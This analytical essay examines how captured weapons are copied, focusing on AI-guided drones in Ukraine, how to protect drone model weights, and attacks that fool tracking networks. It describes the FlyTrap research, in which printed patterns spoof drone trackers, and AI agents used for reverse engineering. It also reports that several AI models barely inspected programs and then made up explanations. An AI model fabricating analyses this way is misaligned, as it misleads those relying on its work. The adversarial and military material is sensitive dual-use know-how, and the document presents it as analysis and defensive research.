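Neither study claims that missing know-how makes copying impossible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Dennis expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. He adds that know-how can matter less over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

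### The copies nobody hears about

Famous successes probably make copying look easier than it is. Suppose states start 100 copying projects and 20 succeed. If historians write about 15 of the successes but only four of the 80 failures, readers will see a success rate of 79 percent (15 of 19) instead of the true 20 percent. Gilli and Gilli make the related complaint that scholars in their field formed their views from countries that had copied well, such as Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Stalin's Soviet Union.

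States have little reason to publish their failures. If a laboratory spends five years on a captured radar and gives up, it leaves a secret file at most, and the radar's original owner may never learn that it tried. Nobody outside Iran can say whether its engineers ever attempted to build an F-14. Unfinished projects also distort the copying times, because only finished copies have one. A table drawn up in 2010 would have had no copying time for the Phoenix missile.

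Copiers and owners also exaggerate. Iran announced the first flight of its RQ-170 copy with film of what was probably a small model, so the 35 months in the table may be much too short. Officials on the owner's side can gain from overstating a rival's success, because a convincing foreign copy helps them argue for a bigger budget. In other cases, an owner would rather play down what it has lost.

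The table is also too small to separate the explanations. Five factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table lists only seven copies.

Researchers have larger samples for knowledge that is easier to count, such as patented inventions. In *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, Schmid (2017) used patents held by organizations that serve the military and found that military technologies spread no more slowly than civilian ones. This finding helps correct arguments based on a few famous aircraft, but patents cover only what their owners have written down and agreed to publish, which is the knowledge that spreads most easily.

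## AI-guided drones captured in the war in Ukraine

Russia first used the V2U, an attack drone with an onboard AI model, in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By 9 June, Ukrainian defence intelligence had published a list of its main parts. Ukraine had many specimens to examine. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, said in May that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

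### Inside the V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven drone that carries a 2.9 kg warhead and launches from a catapult. Its computing module is an Nvidia Jetson Orin on a board from the Chinese company Leetop. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that most of the other parts are Chinese too, including the motor, GPS module, storage drive and rangefinder. The light sensor came from Sony in Japan and a relay from TE Connectivity in Ireland.

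The investigators found only one GPS module in the V2U, which they took as a sign that Russia was relying less on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. They think the drone instead navigates by matching the terrain to photographs stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. An uncompressed colour image with half-metre pixels takes about 12 megabytes per square kilometre, so the drive could hold images of some 10,000 square kilometres, a square 100 km on each side. Beskrestnov estimates that the electric drone flies 40 to 80 km. The drive could therefore hold images of a whole sector of the front, and the images alone might not reveal a particular drone's route.

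Ukrainian intelligence also named two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling the parts. Tracing suppliers is useful to a country whose allies can impose sanctions, though it was of little use to the captors of a B-29 or a MiG-25.

### Autonomy inferred from a missing modem

The V2U drone that Ukraine described in June 2025 had an LTE modem and a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so a Russian pilot could steer it over Ukraine's phone network. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had these modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no external communications. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone.

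The missing modem is good evidence that nobody steered the later drones after launch. It does not show that their software chose the targets, because a basic Shahed also has no operator in flight and simply flies to preset coordinates. To infer that the software chose the targets, investigators also need to find a camera, a computer fast enough to interpret the images, and preferably the program. The V2U has the camera and the computer. CSIS says the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a neural network for finding objects in images, but does not explain how anyone established this.

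In May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then attacked vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. Each had coloured markings on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognize one another. CSIS treats the attack as a sign that the group made its own decisions, but V2Us still had modems that summer, so a pilot could have chosen the targets.

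Even if the software chose these targets, its behaviour does not reveal why. Long War Journal suggests that the model may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have set it to attack both, since soldiers often use civilian vehicles. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* considers it quite feasible for such software to recognize armoured vehicles and howitzers, but doubts that a drone could identify a civilian car carrying soldiers without seeing their uniforms. An investigator who could read the list of target types might settle the question, which is one reason an owner should encrypt it.

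Russian designers may have removed the modem partly because Ukraine was capturing the drones. Once Ukraine knew about the SIM cards, its phone companies could look for and block them. But ordinary jamming may have been reason enough, and nobody outside Russia knows why the designers made the change. Without the modem, Russia can't redirect a drone or call off an attack.

### Which Molniya had the readable computer

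The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Russian drones, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The New York Times published the account on 24 August.

Ordinary Molniyas are much simpler. They began as foam and plywood drones built in volunteer workshops for about $300 each, so a Jetson Orin can cost more than the rest of the aircraft. According to CSIS, the mass-produced versions have a basic homing program. The pilot selects a target, which the program follows as a high-contrast patch of the image if the radio link fails. The program does not identify the object, so a captor who reads it can learn how the drone steers but will not find a list of targets.

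The drones in the Times story reportedly had such a list, which Ukrainian investigators read in the unencrypted code on a Jetson Orin computer. The summaries differ on where this computer came from. According to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), the module and its readable software came from "the wreckage". The Insider writes that experts found the modules in the wreckage of other Russian drones, which also lacked antennas for remote control.

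The Insider's version is more specific and also more likely, because the Zaporizhzhia drone exploded while some others did not. If it is right, the code shows what drones of this type were programmed to find, but not necessarily what the one that killed three people was carrying. The claim that this drone was targeting propane tanks would then be based on its similarity to the others and its flight path. It never reached the tanks, so nobody saw it attack one.

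The evidence is stronger for the hardware than for the code. The newspaper sent photographs of the module to Nvidia, which confirmed what it was. The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists.

For some other Russian weapons, the only public evidence of AI is a chip. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said that the Jetson Orin in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile, "may indicate" the use of AI. The caution is appropriate because a missile could use the same computer to match terrain, recognize a target or process images for some other purpose. Markings on the module show that Nvidia's manufacturers made it in March 2025, so it went from the factory to a missile in Ukrainian hands in at most 17 months, despite export controls.

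### Chips that anyone can buy

Ukraine's public database of parts from Russian weapons had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. CSIS narrowed these to the 705 entries for drone processors, memory and sensors that could support AI.

| Type of part | Number | Share from American companies | Other large suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland (over 20%), the Netherlands (about 8%) |
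| Memory | 122 | 69% | – |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China (16%), Japan (15%) |

CSIS included every processor that could in theory run AI software, so these figures do not mean that Ukraine found 465 AI computers. The figures also count parts by the location of the company's headquarters, not the factory.

Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent of the 705 parts, although the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (2025) says that Russian developers increasingly rely on Chinese components to put AI into drones. These findings can both be right, because the V2U has an American module on a Chinese board, and CSIS itself describes China as the main route by which Western chips reach Russia.

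For Ukraine, these chips are hardly worth copying. Its companies can legally buy a Jetson Orin, with documentation and support that a wreck doesn't provide. The Soviet engineers who took apart a B-29 had no such alternative. Most of what Ukraine can gain from the captured computer is in its memory.

### Russian examinations of the Bumblebee and the Hornet

Russian specialists have examined American drones too. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes two Russian technical intelligence reports on the Bumblebee, a quadcopter that can finish an attack without its pilot. A venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, supplied it to Ukraine. For one of the reports, the specialists took apart a damaged Bumblebee recovered from the front. They rated its chips and motherboard as equal to those of the world's leading manufacturers, noted faults typical of a prototype,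 and predicted that its uses would expand. These reports are better evidence than most public claims about captured drones, because they were meant to inform the Russian military, not the press.

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone from Swift Beat, another company in Schmidt's group. It has a wingspan of just over two metres, flies up to 150 km and costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000. Ukrainian crews use it against vehicles on roads far behind the Russian front. In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured and disassembled one. According to the article, they had reverse-engineered the hardware but had not benefited from the software. It does not describe a Russian copy in flight, and a Ukrainian outlet would have had trouble learning how far Russian programmers had got.

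The Hornet's computer also uses civilian technology. Ten ("Shadow"), a Russian maker of drone detectors, said in July that the drone's vision software, PRISMA, runs on a Qualcomm chip of the kind used in smartphones, according to Lenta.ru's *В американских дронах нашли чипы из смартфонов* (2026).

### What Dmitry Kuzyakin claims

Most public claims about the Hornet's software come from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of the Centre for Integrated Unmanned Solutions, a Russian drone developer. His company benefits if people believe it understands the best American drones. Russian state media carried many of his remarks.

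In June 2026 Kuzyakin said that Hornets ignored Russian jamming because they used optical odometry. In this method, the computer measures how fast the ground moves across the camera's view and works out the drone's speed:

ground speed = height × angular speed of the ground directly below

If a Hornet is at 400 metres and its camera shows the ground below moving by 4.3 degrees (0.075 radians) per second, the drone is flying at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. By adding up speed and direction over time, the computer can estimate how far the drone has flown. The errors also add up, so if the distance is wrong by 1 percent, the drone will be a kilometre off after 100 km.

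On 19 July Kuzyakin warned that a drone might hit a bus full of children because the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code (Feshchuk, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*).

On 27 October he played down the same software. He said that the Hornet does not have its coordinates, only its starting point, its direction and the distance to fly. It flies to a road, turns along it as the stored map directs, and switches on a recognition system that searches for the types of object listed in its database. Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) presents this as debunking a myth about "smart AI". Sputnik Brasil's *'Confunde caminhões com ônibus'* (2026) adds that the system can confuse similar objects, such as trucks and buses.

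His July and October statements are compatible, because a program can choose a target without a person while only matching shapes to a list. The routine he described also suits optical odometry, since a drone that is a kilometre off course can still reach a long road. But he could have worked much of this out from the Hornet's flights and attacks, so the October description does not prove that his engineers had read the software.

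On 6 December Kuzyakin went further, telling the news agency TASS that his engineers had opened the Hornet's "brains" with neural network hacking algorithms and a system for simulating flight. Mironov (2026) reports in *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* that, according to Kuzyakin, the engineers had put the computer into a "cybernetic sleep" in which it flew missions and found and destroyed targets until they understood how it worked. He also said they had gained access to protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian military used.

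Such a test is technically plausible. Engineers can connect a drone's computer to a simulator that supplies artificial camera images and sensor readings. The computer responds with steering commands, which the simulator uses to calculate the next image. The engineers can then change one thing at a time, such as the colour of a truck or a net over its roof, and see whether the drone still attacks. The test is similar to the mock combat that American pilots flew against captured MiGs, but it runs in software and carries no risk of a crash.

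Engineers with a captured drone might be able to study its AI model even if the owner has encrypted the weights, because the drone's computer has to decrypt them to use them. If the engineers can start the computer normally, they can study what the model does without reading the file that stores the weights. They would fail if starting the computer required a code that the crew had to enter, or if the drone had already erased its decryption key.

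Nothing in the reports of 6 December verifies the claim. They include no code, technical description or recordings of the simulated flights. A news search that day found no Ukrainian or American response, although there had been little time for one. If the claim is true, Russia gained access to the software about seven months after the first reports that it had captured a Hornet, though Kuzyakin's engineers may have received their Hornet later.

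Even a successful break-in would not amount to copying the Hornet. Kuzyakin did not say that a Russian drone was running the Hornet's software, or that his engineers had extracted the model's weights. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) reports that the engineers want to use what they learn in highly autonomous Russian drones, and that they are interested in American mistakes as well as achievements.

Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator quoted in Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), predicted that the break-in would allow Russia to adapt the Hornet's machine vision for its own military and space projects. He also expected Russia to learn the drone's radio frequencies and adjust its jammers. The adjusted jammers would help against Hornets that carry Starlink terminals or radio modems, but they would not interfere with navigation by camera.

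### What an enemy's model would add

Russia already has free models it can use. CSIS found that Russian developers build military and government applications on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. These are mainly language models and would not guide a small drone to a truck, but free models exist for that job too. YOLOv5, which the V2U reportedly runs, has been available online since 2020. Its small standard version has about seven million weights and is roughly 14 megabytes.

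The standard YOLOv5 recognizes 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars, buses and trucks, but not tanks or howitzers. A military developer has to train it further on labelled pictures of those targets, taken from the angles and distances at which a drone sees them. If Ukraine recovered the V2U's weights, the results of this extra training would be almost the only part it couldn't have downloaded.

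The additional training would also be aimed at the wrong army, because Russia trains its models to find Ukrainian equipment and Ukraine needs to find Russian equipment. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and similar civilian trucks, but each side has much more footage of its enemy's vehicles than it could get from a captured model. Russian companies have reportedly retrained the networks of the Lancet, an attack drone, on larger and better collections of images. Another Russian system, Mushtra-E, automates checking new footage, retraining a model and sending it back to the drones.

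A captured recognition model should therefore be more useful for defence than for attack. If the V2U's model looks for Ukrainian howitzers, Ukrainian crews can use it to test their camouflage. Navigation software is more worth copying, because measuring speed from a moving image works the same way over either side's territory. That may be why Russian engineers are interested in the Hornet, even if they have no interest in its list of targets.

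Neither army has publicly shown how much such knowledge helped. Sputnik Brasil says that Russian forces successfully jam Hornets, detect them by radar and shoot them down with small arms. Soldiers could develop these methods without opening the drone's computer, and the claim about jamming is hard to reconcile with what Kuzyakin said in June. Ukraine has not said whether the code from the Molniya led to new camouflage or decoys, and would be foolish to announce it.

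None of these accounts documents either side using the other's trained model in its own weapons. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it has not happened, since an army doing so would want to keep it secret.

The simplest way to reuse a captured Ukrainian guidance module would be to attach it to another drone, which would not require reading the weights. If a Ukrainian drone crashed without exploding, Russian technicians could try this with one of their own, much as Israel put captured K-13s on its Mirages. The modules that CSIS describes come with their software installed and fit many kinds of drone. One manufacturer, NORDA Dynamics, had delivered more than 50,000 of its Underdog modules by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. The Underdog follows whatever its pilot locks on to, so it does not matter whose vehicles appeared in its training data. Each intact module the Russians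 found would give them one more guided drone.

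## Where the hardware precedents fail for neural network weights

A captured guidance module can steer one drone at a time. If technicians can also read the weights stored on it, they can copy them and steer as many drones as they have suitable computers for. By contrast, the Soviet engineers who took apart a B-29 to produce the Tu-4 still had to build each aircraft.

### An exact copy in seconds

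The size of a weight file depends only on how many weights there are and how many binary digits (bits) the owner uses to store each one:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

| Type of network | Weights | Bits per weight | File size | Copying time at 100 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for recognizing objects | 10 million | 8 | 10 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| Small language model | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | 35 seconds |

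Drones mostly carry small networks. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that models running on drone hardware take far longer to decide than a battle allows if they reason about what they see.

A computer can compare a copy of a weights file with the original bit by bit. If they match, the copy will give the same answers to the same pictures. The contractor who copied worn MiG-21 brakes for the Americans reproduced the wear because he could not know the original dimensions, but a file has no wear or tolerances to guess. The captor can copy it without drawings, alloys or a factory, and without understanding why any weight has the value it has.

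Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity protects modern weapons from copying, but it does not protect a readable file. The larger network in the table has 700 times as many weights as the smaller one, but copying it takes only 35 seconds.

### Soviet computers and IBM's programs

The closest historical precedent is civilian. In the 1960s IBM introduced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. The Soviet Union and its allies answered with a series called Ryad, which *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes as effectively a reverse engineering of IBM's. One attraction was the large stock of programs that already existed for IBM's machines, which Soviet planners wanted to use, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973).

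The Soviet bloc took years to copy IBM's System/360. The first IBM machines date from 1964 and 1965, and the bloc tested its first prototypes in 1971. The official history dates the decision to copy IBM to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, writes that a senior Soviet official had revealed the decision at least five years earlier. The prototypes therefore came somewhere between two and seven years after the decision.

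Mass production was even harder. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) found that the bloc had built only 10 to 15 percent of the computers it had planned for 1971 to 1975. In 1973 a medium-sized Ryad cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, while a comparable IBM machine cost about $250,000. The CIA thought that secretly obtained IBM computers had probably helped engineers reach a prototype sooner, but had not shortened the step from prototype to mass production.

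Copied software could run once a sufficiently similar machine existed. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) describes an East German model, the ES-1040, that ran an unmodified IBM operating system and application programs without any problems. But an IBM program failed when Hungarian specialists tried it on another model, the ES-1020. IBM's lowest-level code, which controlled the circuits directly, was almost useless to the Soviets because their circuits ran at different speeds. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

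Much of this trouble arose because the copied computers differed from the originals. Someone who captures a drone today can often avoid the problem by buying the same computing module, and so skip the slowest part of the Ryad programme.

Soviet users could easily duplicate Western application programs, but the CIA found that they were slow to put them to use because they lacked good documentation, maintenance and experience with large software projects. Buying the right computer would not have solved this problem. The system commands were also in English, and some operators had to work with a dictionary.

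### Running a captured model

A captor cannot run a network from the weight file alone. The captor also has to know the order of the calculations, which may be easy to find out because many developers use published network designs. Images have to be prepared as the owner prepared them. If the network takes brightness values between 0 and 1 and the captor's camera supplies values between 0 and 255, the answers will be nonsense. The output may be only a number, such as "class 3", and the captor needs the owner's list to learn that class 3 means a truck.

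The program that steers the drone must also suit the camera. Suppose the network finds a truck 40 pixels to the right of the centre of an image 640 pixels wide. If the camera sees 60 degrees from side to side, each pixel covers about 0.09 degrees, and the drone should turn by almost 4 degrees. If the camera sees only 30 degrees, the correct turn is half that, and a program written for the wider camera would make the drone turn too far.

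A captor can avoid most of this work by copying the module's whole storage drive instead of only the weight file. If the drive is not encrypted, the copy includes the surrounding program, the settings and the list of targets. The copy should then run on another module of the same type with the same camera, unless the owner has tied the software to a particular chip.

A copied model may still perform badly in a new place. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a network's accuracy can fall rapidly outside the conditions it was trained for, even when a person would consider the change irrelevant. For example, a targeting model trained on pictures of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. This matters less to the two armies in Ukraine, which fight over the same ground,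 than it would to a country that bought the model from one of them.

### Searching a model for weaknesses

A captor may gain more by learning how to fool a model than by running it. White-box access, which means having the weights and structure, makes this much easier. Imagine a tiny network that calculates a score for "truck" from the brightness of three spots in an image:

score = 4 × first spot − 1 × second spot + 0.5 × third spot

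Anyone who can read the weights can see immediately that darkening the first spot lowers the score most. An engineer without the weights has to try many changes and watch the results. Real networks have millions of weights, but a computer can use them to calculate which changes to an image would affect the answer most.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, tested what such access allows. They studied small drones that follow a person automatically. The software draws a box around the person and flies so that the box stays the same size, because a shrinking box normally means that the person is moving away. The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, printed patterns on umbrellas that made the software shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then came closer to compensate:

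new distance = old distance × height of the false box ÷ height of the true box

If a drone is following at 12 metres and the false box is half as tall as the true one, the drone will move in to 6 metres. The researchers also designed patterns that kept shrinking the box as the drone approached.

The researchers designed the umbrellas with full knowledge of four tracking networks. They argued that an attacker could get the same knowledge by buying a drone and reverse engineering it, but they did not do this because the four networks were already public. For safety, one of them carried the drone by hand in the white-box tests instead of flying it, moving it forward until the false box reached the size of the original one.

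The ordinary patterns never brought the drone within half a metre, while the patterns designed to keep pulling it closer did so in every trial, against both networks the researchers tried them on. Both kinds brought the drone within the 9-metre range of a net gun in every trial, but this is less impressive because some trials began at 6 metres.

The researchers then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones in flight, without knowing what networks they used. Only one pattern worked, a crude, vaguely human shape. It drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in six flights out of ten, but never made it crash. The other two drones, which are lighter and follow at about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights out of ten. So white-box access was not essential for fooling a drone, but none of the more refined patterns worked on the commercial ones.

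The finding that matters for weapons is that a printed pattern can control where a tracking network draws its box. An umbrella that attracts drones would be a poor defence against an attack drone, which is already trying to get closer, but a captor could use a military model to look for patterns that hide a vehicle or move the box to a decoy. This search would take time. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, an article from Military.com, the university team began its research in early 2024 and spent about a year on experiments. A military laboratory with more staff might be faster, but it would have to deal with vehicles at longer ranges and in worse weather.

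### Retraining and imitation

A captor can also use the weights as a starting point and train the network further on its own labelled pictures, using the same method as the owner. This usually takes far fewer pictures than training from scratch, because the network can already detect edges, wheels and other general features.

A captured model gives an adversary a head start in training its own, but free models offer the same head start. The captured one therefore helps only by what the owner's extra training added. That could be considerable if the training used rare data, such as thermal images of vehicles under netting, and close to nothing if it used ordinary daylight pictures.

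A captor can imitate a captured model without reading its weights by showing it many pictures, recording its answers and training a new network to give the same ones. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) cites such methods to argue that keeping weights secret does little to stop military AI from spreading. Its argument concerns large commercial models that anyone can query over the internet, whereas a captor can query a drone's model only if the captured module still works.

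A captor with a working module could imitate its network with little labor. A module that processes 20 images per second can label 72,000 in an hour. A person who needs ten seconds per image would take 200 hours to label the same images. The new network would also learn the old one's mistakes, so the captor would have to check the labels or mix in some of its own.

The evidence that retraining or imitation would work comes from civilian models, not from any well-documented case of an army doing either with an enemy's model. Both methods are also less useful because a captured model has mostly learned to find the captor's own equipment.

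### One loss can expose the fleet

Every drone with the same software version carries the same weights, so a captor needs only one readable module to study or copy the model they all use. By contrast, when the Soviet Union got a Sidewinder, it gained a single missile and left the United States with all its others.

The risk therefore grows with the number of flights. Suppose that half of all sorties end with the loss of the drone, and that 1 percent of the lost drones leave weights the enemy can read. These figures are purely illustrative. The chance of exposure is then 0.5 percent per sortie, and over many sorties it is

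chance of at least one exposure = 1 − 0.995^(number of sorties)

After 139 sorties the chance is just over 50 percent, and after 1,000 it is about 99 percent.

Better protection reduces the risk per sortie, but the risk still accumulates over many sorties. If only one lost drone in 10,000 left readable weights, the chance of losing at least one readable copy over 1,000 sorties would fall to about 5 percent. Over 9,000 sorties, it would be 36 percent again. Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, although most of them carry no such model.

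The formula also assumes that each loss is an independent risk, which is probably wrong. Nearly every intact module is readable if the owner forgot to encrypt them, as seems to have happened with the Russian Molniyas, and perhaps none is if the owner encrypted them well. An owner should therefore worry less about the average drone than about a mistake that affects all of them.

An owner could limit the damage by giving different units different versions. If ten versions flew 100 sorties each, each would have a 39 percent chance of exposure under the original assumptions, so about four would be exposed on average. But the owner would have to test ten models instead of one, and the versions might all have the same weaknesses.

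### Where the owner keeps the key

As with cipher machines, encryption protects a weight file only if the captor does not also get the key. But the drone needs the key too, so the owner has to decide where to keep it.

| Where the key is | What a captor finds in the wreck | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stored permanently on the drone | The encrypted file and the key | Almost none, because the drone can start by itself |
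| Loaded before launch and held only in working memory | The encrypted file alone, if the power has failed | An extra step before every flight, and failure if the power drops out in the air |
| Kept at a base and sent by radio | The encrypted file alone, if the key never arrived | Dependence on a radio link that the enemy can jam |

A key stored on the drone is weaker because the captor can attack it in a laboratory, with unlimited time and any equipment it can buy. Designers can put the key in a chip that resists opening and releases the key only to approved software. The captor then has to defeat the chip, but only once if every drone has the same key.

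A key kept elsewhere is safer, but a short code typed in by the crew is not enough by itself. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and a computer trying one per second would get through them all in under three hours. Either the code has to unlock a chip that limits the number of attempts, or the crew has to load a much longer key from a separate device.

Even good encryption does not protect the weights on a drone that lands intact with its power on, because the key and the decrypted weights are in its memory. It also cannot stop a captor from running images through a module that still starts normally.

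### When an update closes a weakness

The owner keeps the training pipeline, and so can produce the next version better than someone who has captured a single file. Copying IBM left the Soviet bloc in a similar position. In the mid-1970s, its general-purpose computers were about seven years behind the West's. The CIA expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a gap of some 15 years.

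Retraining makes a stolen model out of date only if the owner is faster than the captor. Suppose an owner issues a new model every 30 days and the captor recovers a drone on the first day. If the captor needs 21 days to find a weakness and tell its troops, they can exploit it for nine days. An owner who updates every two weeks would leave them no time.

This calculation assumes that the new version does not have the old weakness. *FlyTrap* offers some indirect evidence, because the researchers tested whether patterns made for one tracking network also worked on the other three. They used a score that reflects how often and how far a pattern shrank the box:

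| Type of pattern | Average score on the network it was made for | Average score on the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to keep pulling the drone closer | 53.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary | 33.9% | 13.1% |

The most finely tuned patterns lost nearly all their effect on a different network, so an update might defeat such attacks. The ordinary patterns were weaker but kept more of their effect when the network changed. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because some of them look like a standing person, a shape that any network trained to follow people may respond to.

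Successive versions of one military model probably have more in common than these networks did, because the owner usually starts from the previous weights and adds new pictures to the old collection. If none of the pictures show trucks through smoke, both versions are likely to have trouble with smoke. A weakness can also lie outside the weights. The umbrella worked partly because the drones judged distance from the size of the box, and a new network would not change that rule. The researchers suspect that the DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed because it checks its tracking more carefully than the lighter drones do.

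An update closes a weakness only if it removes the cause, whether that is missing training pictures, a poor camera or a bad steering rule. The owner can check this by trying the old trick on the new model, then trying variations adapted to that model. If the trick fooled the old version in 80 percent of trials and the new one in 75, the enemy can keep using it. The owner must also check that the update hasn't made anything else worse. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, where training on crash data taught the cars to swerve so sharply that they crashed more often.

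A new model also protects only the drones that have it. According to a defence official cited by Steckler, the captain of an American warship fighting Yemen's Houthis in 2024 put off an AI software update because he was not sure how the system would behave in combat. That was reasonable for one ship, but if many commanders did the same, the enemy could keep using what it had learned from the old version.

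### AI agents and the surrounding code

The owner's lead depends on how long the captor's analysis takes, and AI is making some of that work much faster. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small programs to reverse engineer without the source code, the readable text that programmers write. The models could use the same analysis software as 48 people who had worked on the programs in an earlier study. The researchers scored each written explanation out of seven and compared the models with the ten best people on each program.

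| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people, average score | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Average time, people | 75 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Average time, these three models | 10.5 minutes | 11 minutes |

The three models matched the best people, and were about seven times as fast on one program and four times as fast on the other. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a military laboratory could run it on its own computers without telling any company what the laboratory was examining.

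The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 attempts that scored zero, the model hardly looked at the program and then made up an explanation. A captor would need people who could recognize a false answer.

The two programs were also small. The strongest models read large parts of a program at once. To test the limits of this method, Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 2 to 39 percent, depending on the type, were too long for a model that can hold a million tokens (pieces of text).

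Engineers can get around this limit by dividing a large program among many agents. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust (Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 agents working in parallel translated 535,496 lines in about two days. Fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the new version from compiling took about 12 more hours. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents a line.

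Sumner works for Anthropic, so he has a reason to present the project favourably. But the company has used the new version in one of its own products since June, and Willison writes that hardly anyone noticed the change, which is good evidence that it works.

Translating Bun was easier than reverse engineering a drone's software would be, because Sumner had the source code. A captor has to recover the program's meaning first, as in the experiment with the two small programs. Nobody has published a test of both steps on a captured weapon. Still, a captor can now give agents much of the work of adapting somebody else's software, which held up the Soviet bloc in the 1970s. The CIA reported that young Soviet programmers found translating IBM's software so tedious that their managers had trouble motivating them.

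AI agents help the captor mainly with the ordinary code around the network, such as the steering program and the list of targets. An agent cannot read the weights and find the part that means "truck", because weights are not instructions. It can, however, write a simulator, run thousands of test images through the model and sort the results. If this cut the captor's analysis from 21 days to three, its troops could exploit a weakness for 27 days of a 30-day update cycle instead of nine. The owner can also use agents to test and correct its models faster, so the captor will not necessarily gain an advantage.

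### Copying a model and making use of it

Some people expect military AI to spread faster than earlier weapons because software is easy to copy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so armies can easily adapt civilian advances. Steckler agrees that software-only tools are simpler to build and supply in large numbers.

But most of his study covers what slows armies down after they have the software. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone's computer perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. Engineers in Ukraine spend hours getting new AI software to work with drones from different workshops. Soldiers there say that a pilot of a small attack drone needs about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst attributes at least 80 percent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill.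 Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even though autonomous systems were becoming more available.

Data may be the scarcest resource. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an AI system's training data sets it apart, since its chips and programming methods are familiar and widely available. As recently as 2024, the manager of one of the US Army's main AI projects said that the Army's data was unlabelled and scattered across the organization. A captured model contains some of what its owner learned from good data, but the captor cannot use it to keep up with an enemy who changes equipment and tactics.

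The two views are about different stages, and the System/360 clones support both. Soviet users could easily copy application programs but took years to get much out of them. An army without trained pilots, suitable drones or its own data would likewise gain little from a stolen model. Russia and Ukraine have all three and could use a stolen model quickly, but they also have their own models, so they would gain less from another.

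The shortage of data and pilots matters much less if the captor only wants to defeat the model. For that, it needs a readable file or a working module, some capable analysts, and pictures of its own vehicles, which it can take itself. Its soldiers only have to change their camouflage or decoys rather than learn to fly anything new, and they can do that long before a factory could deliver a copied drone.
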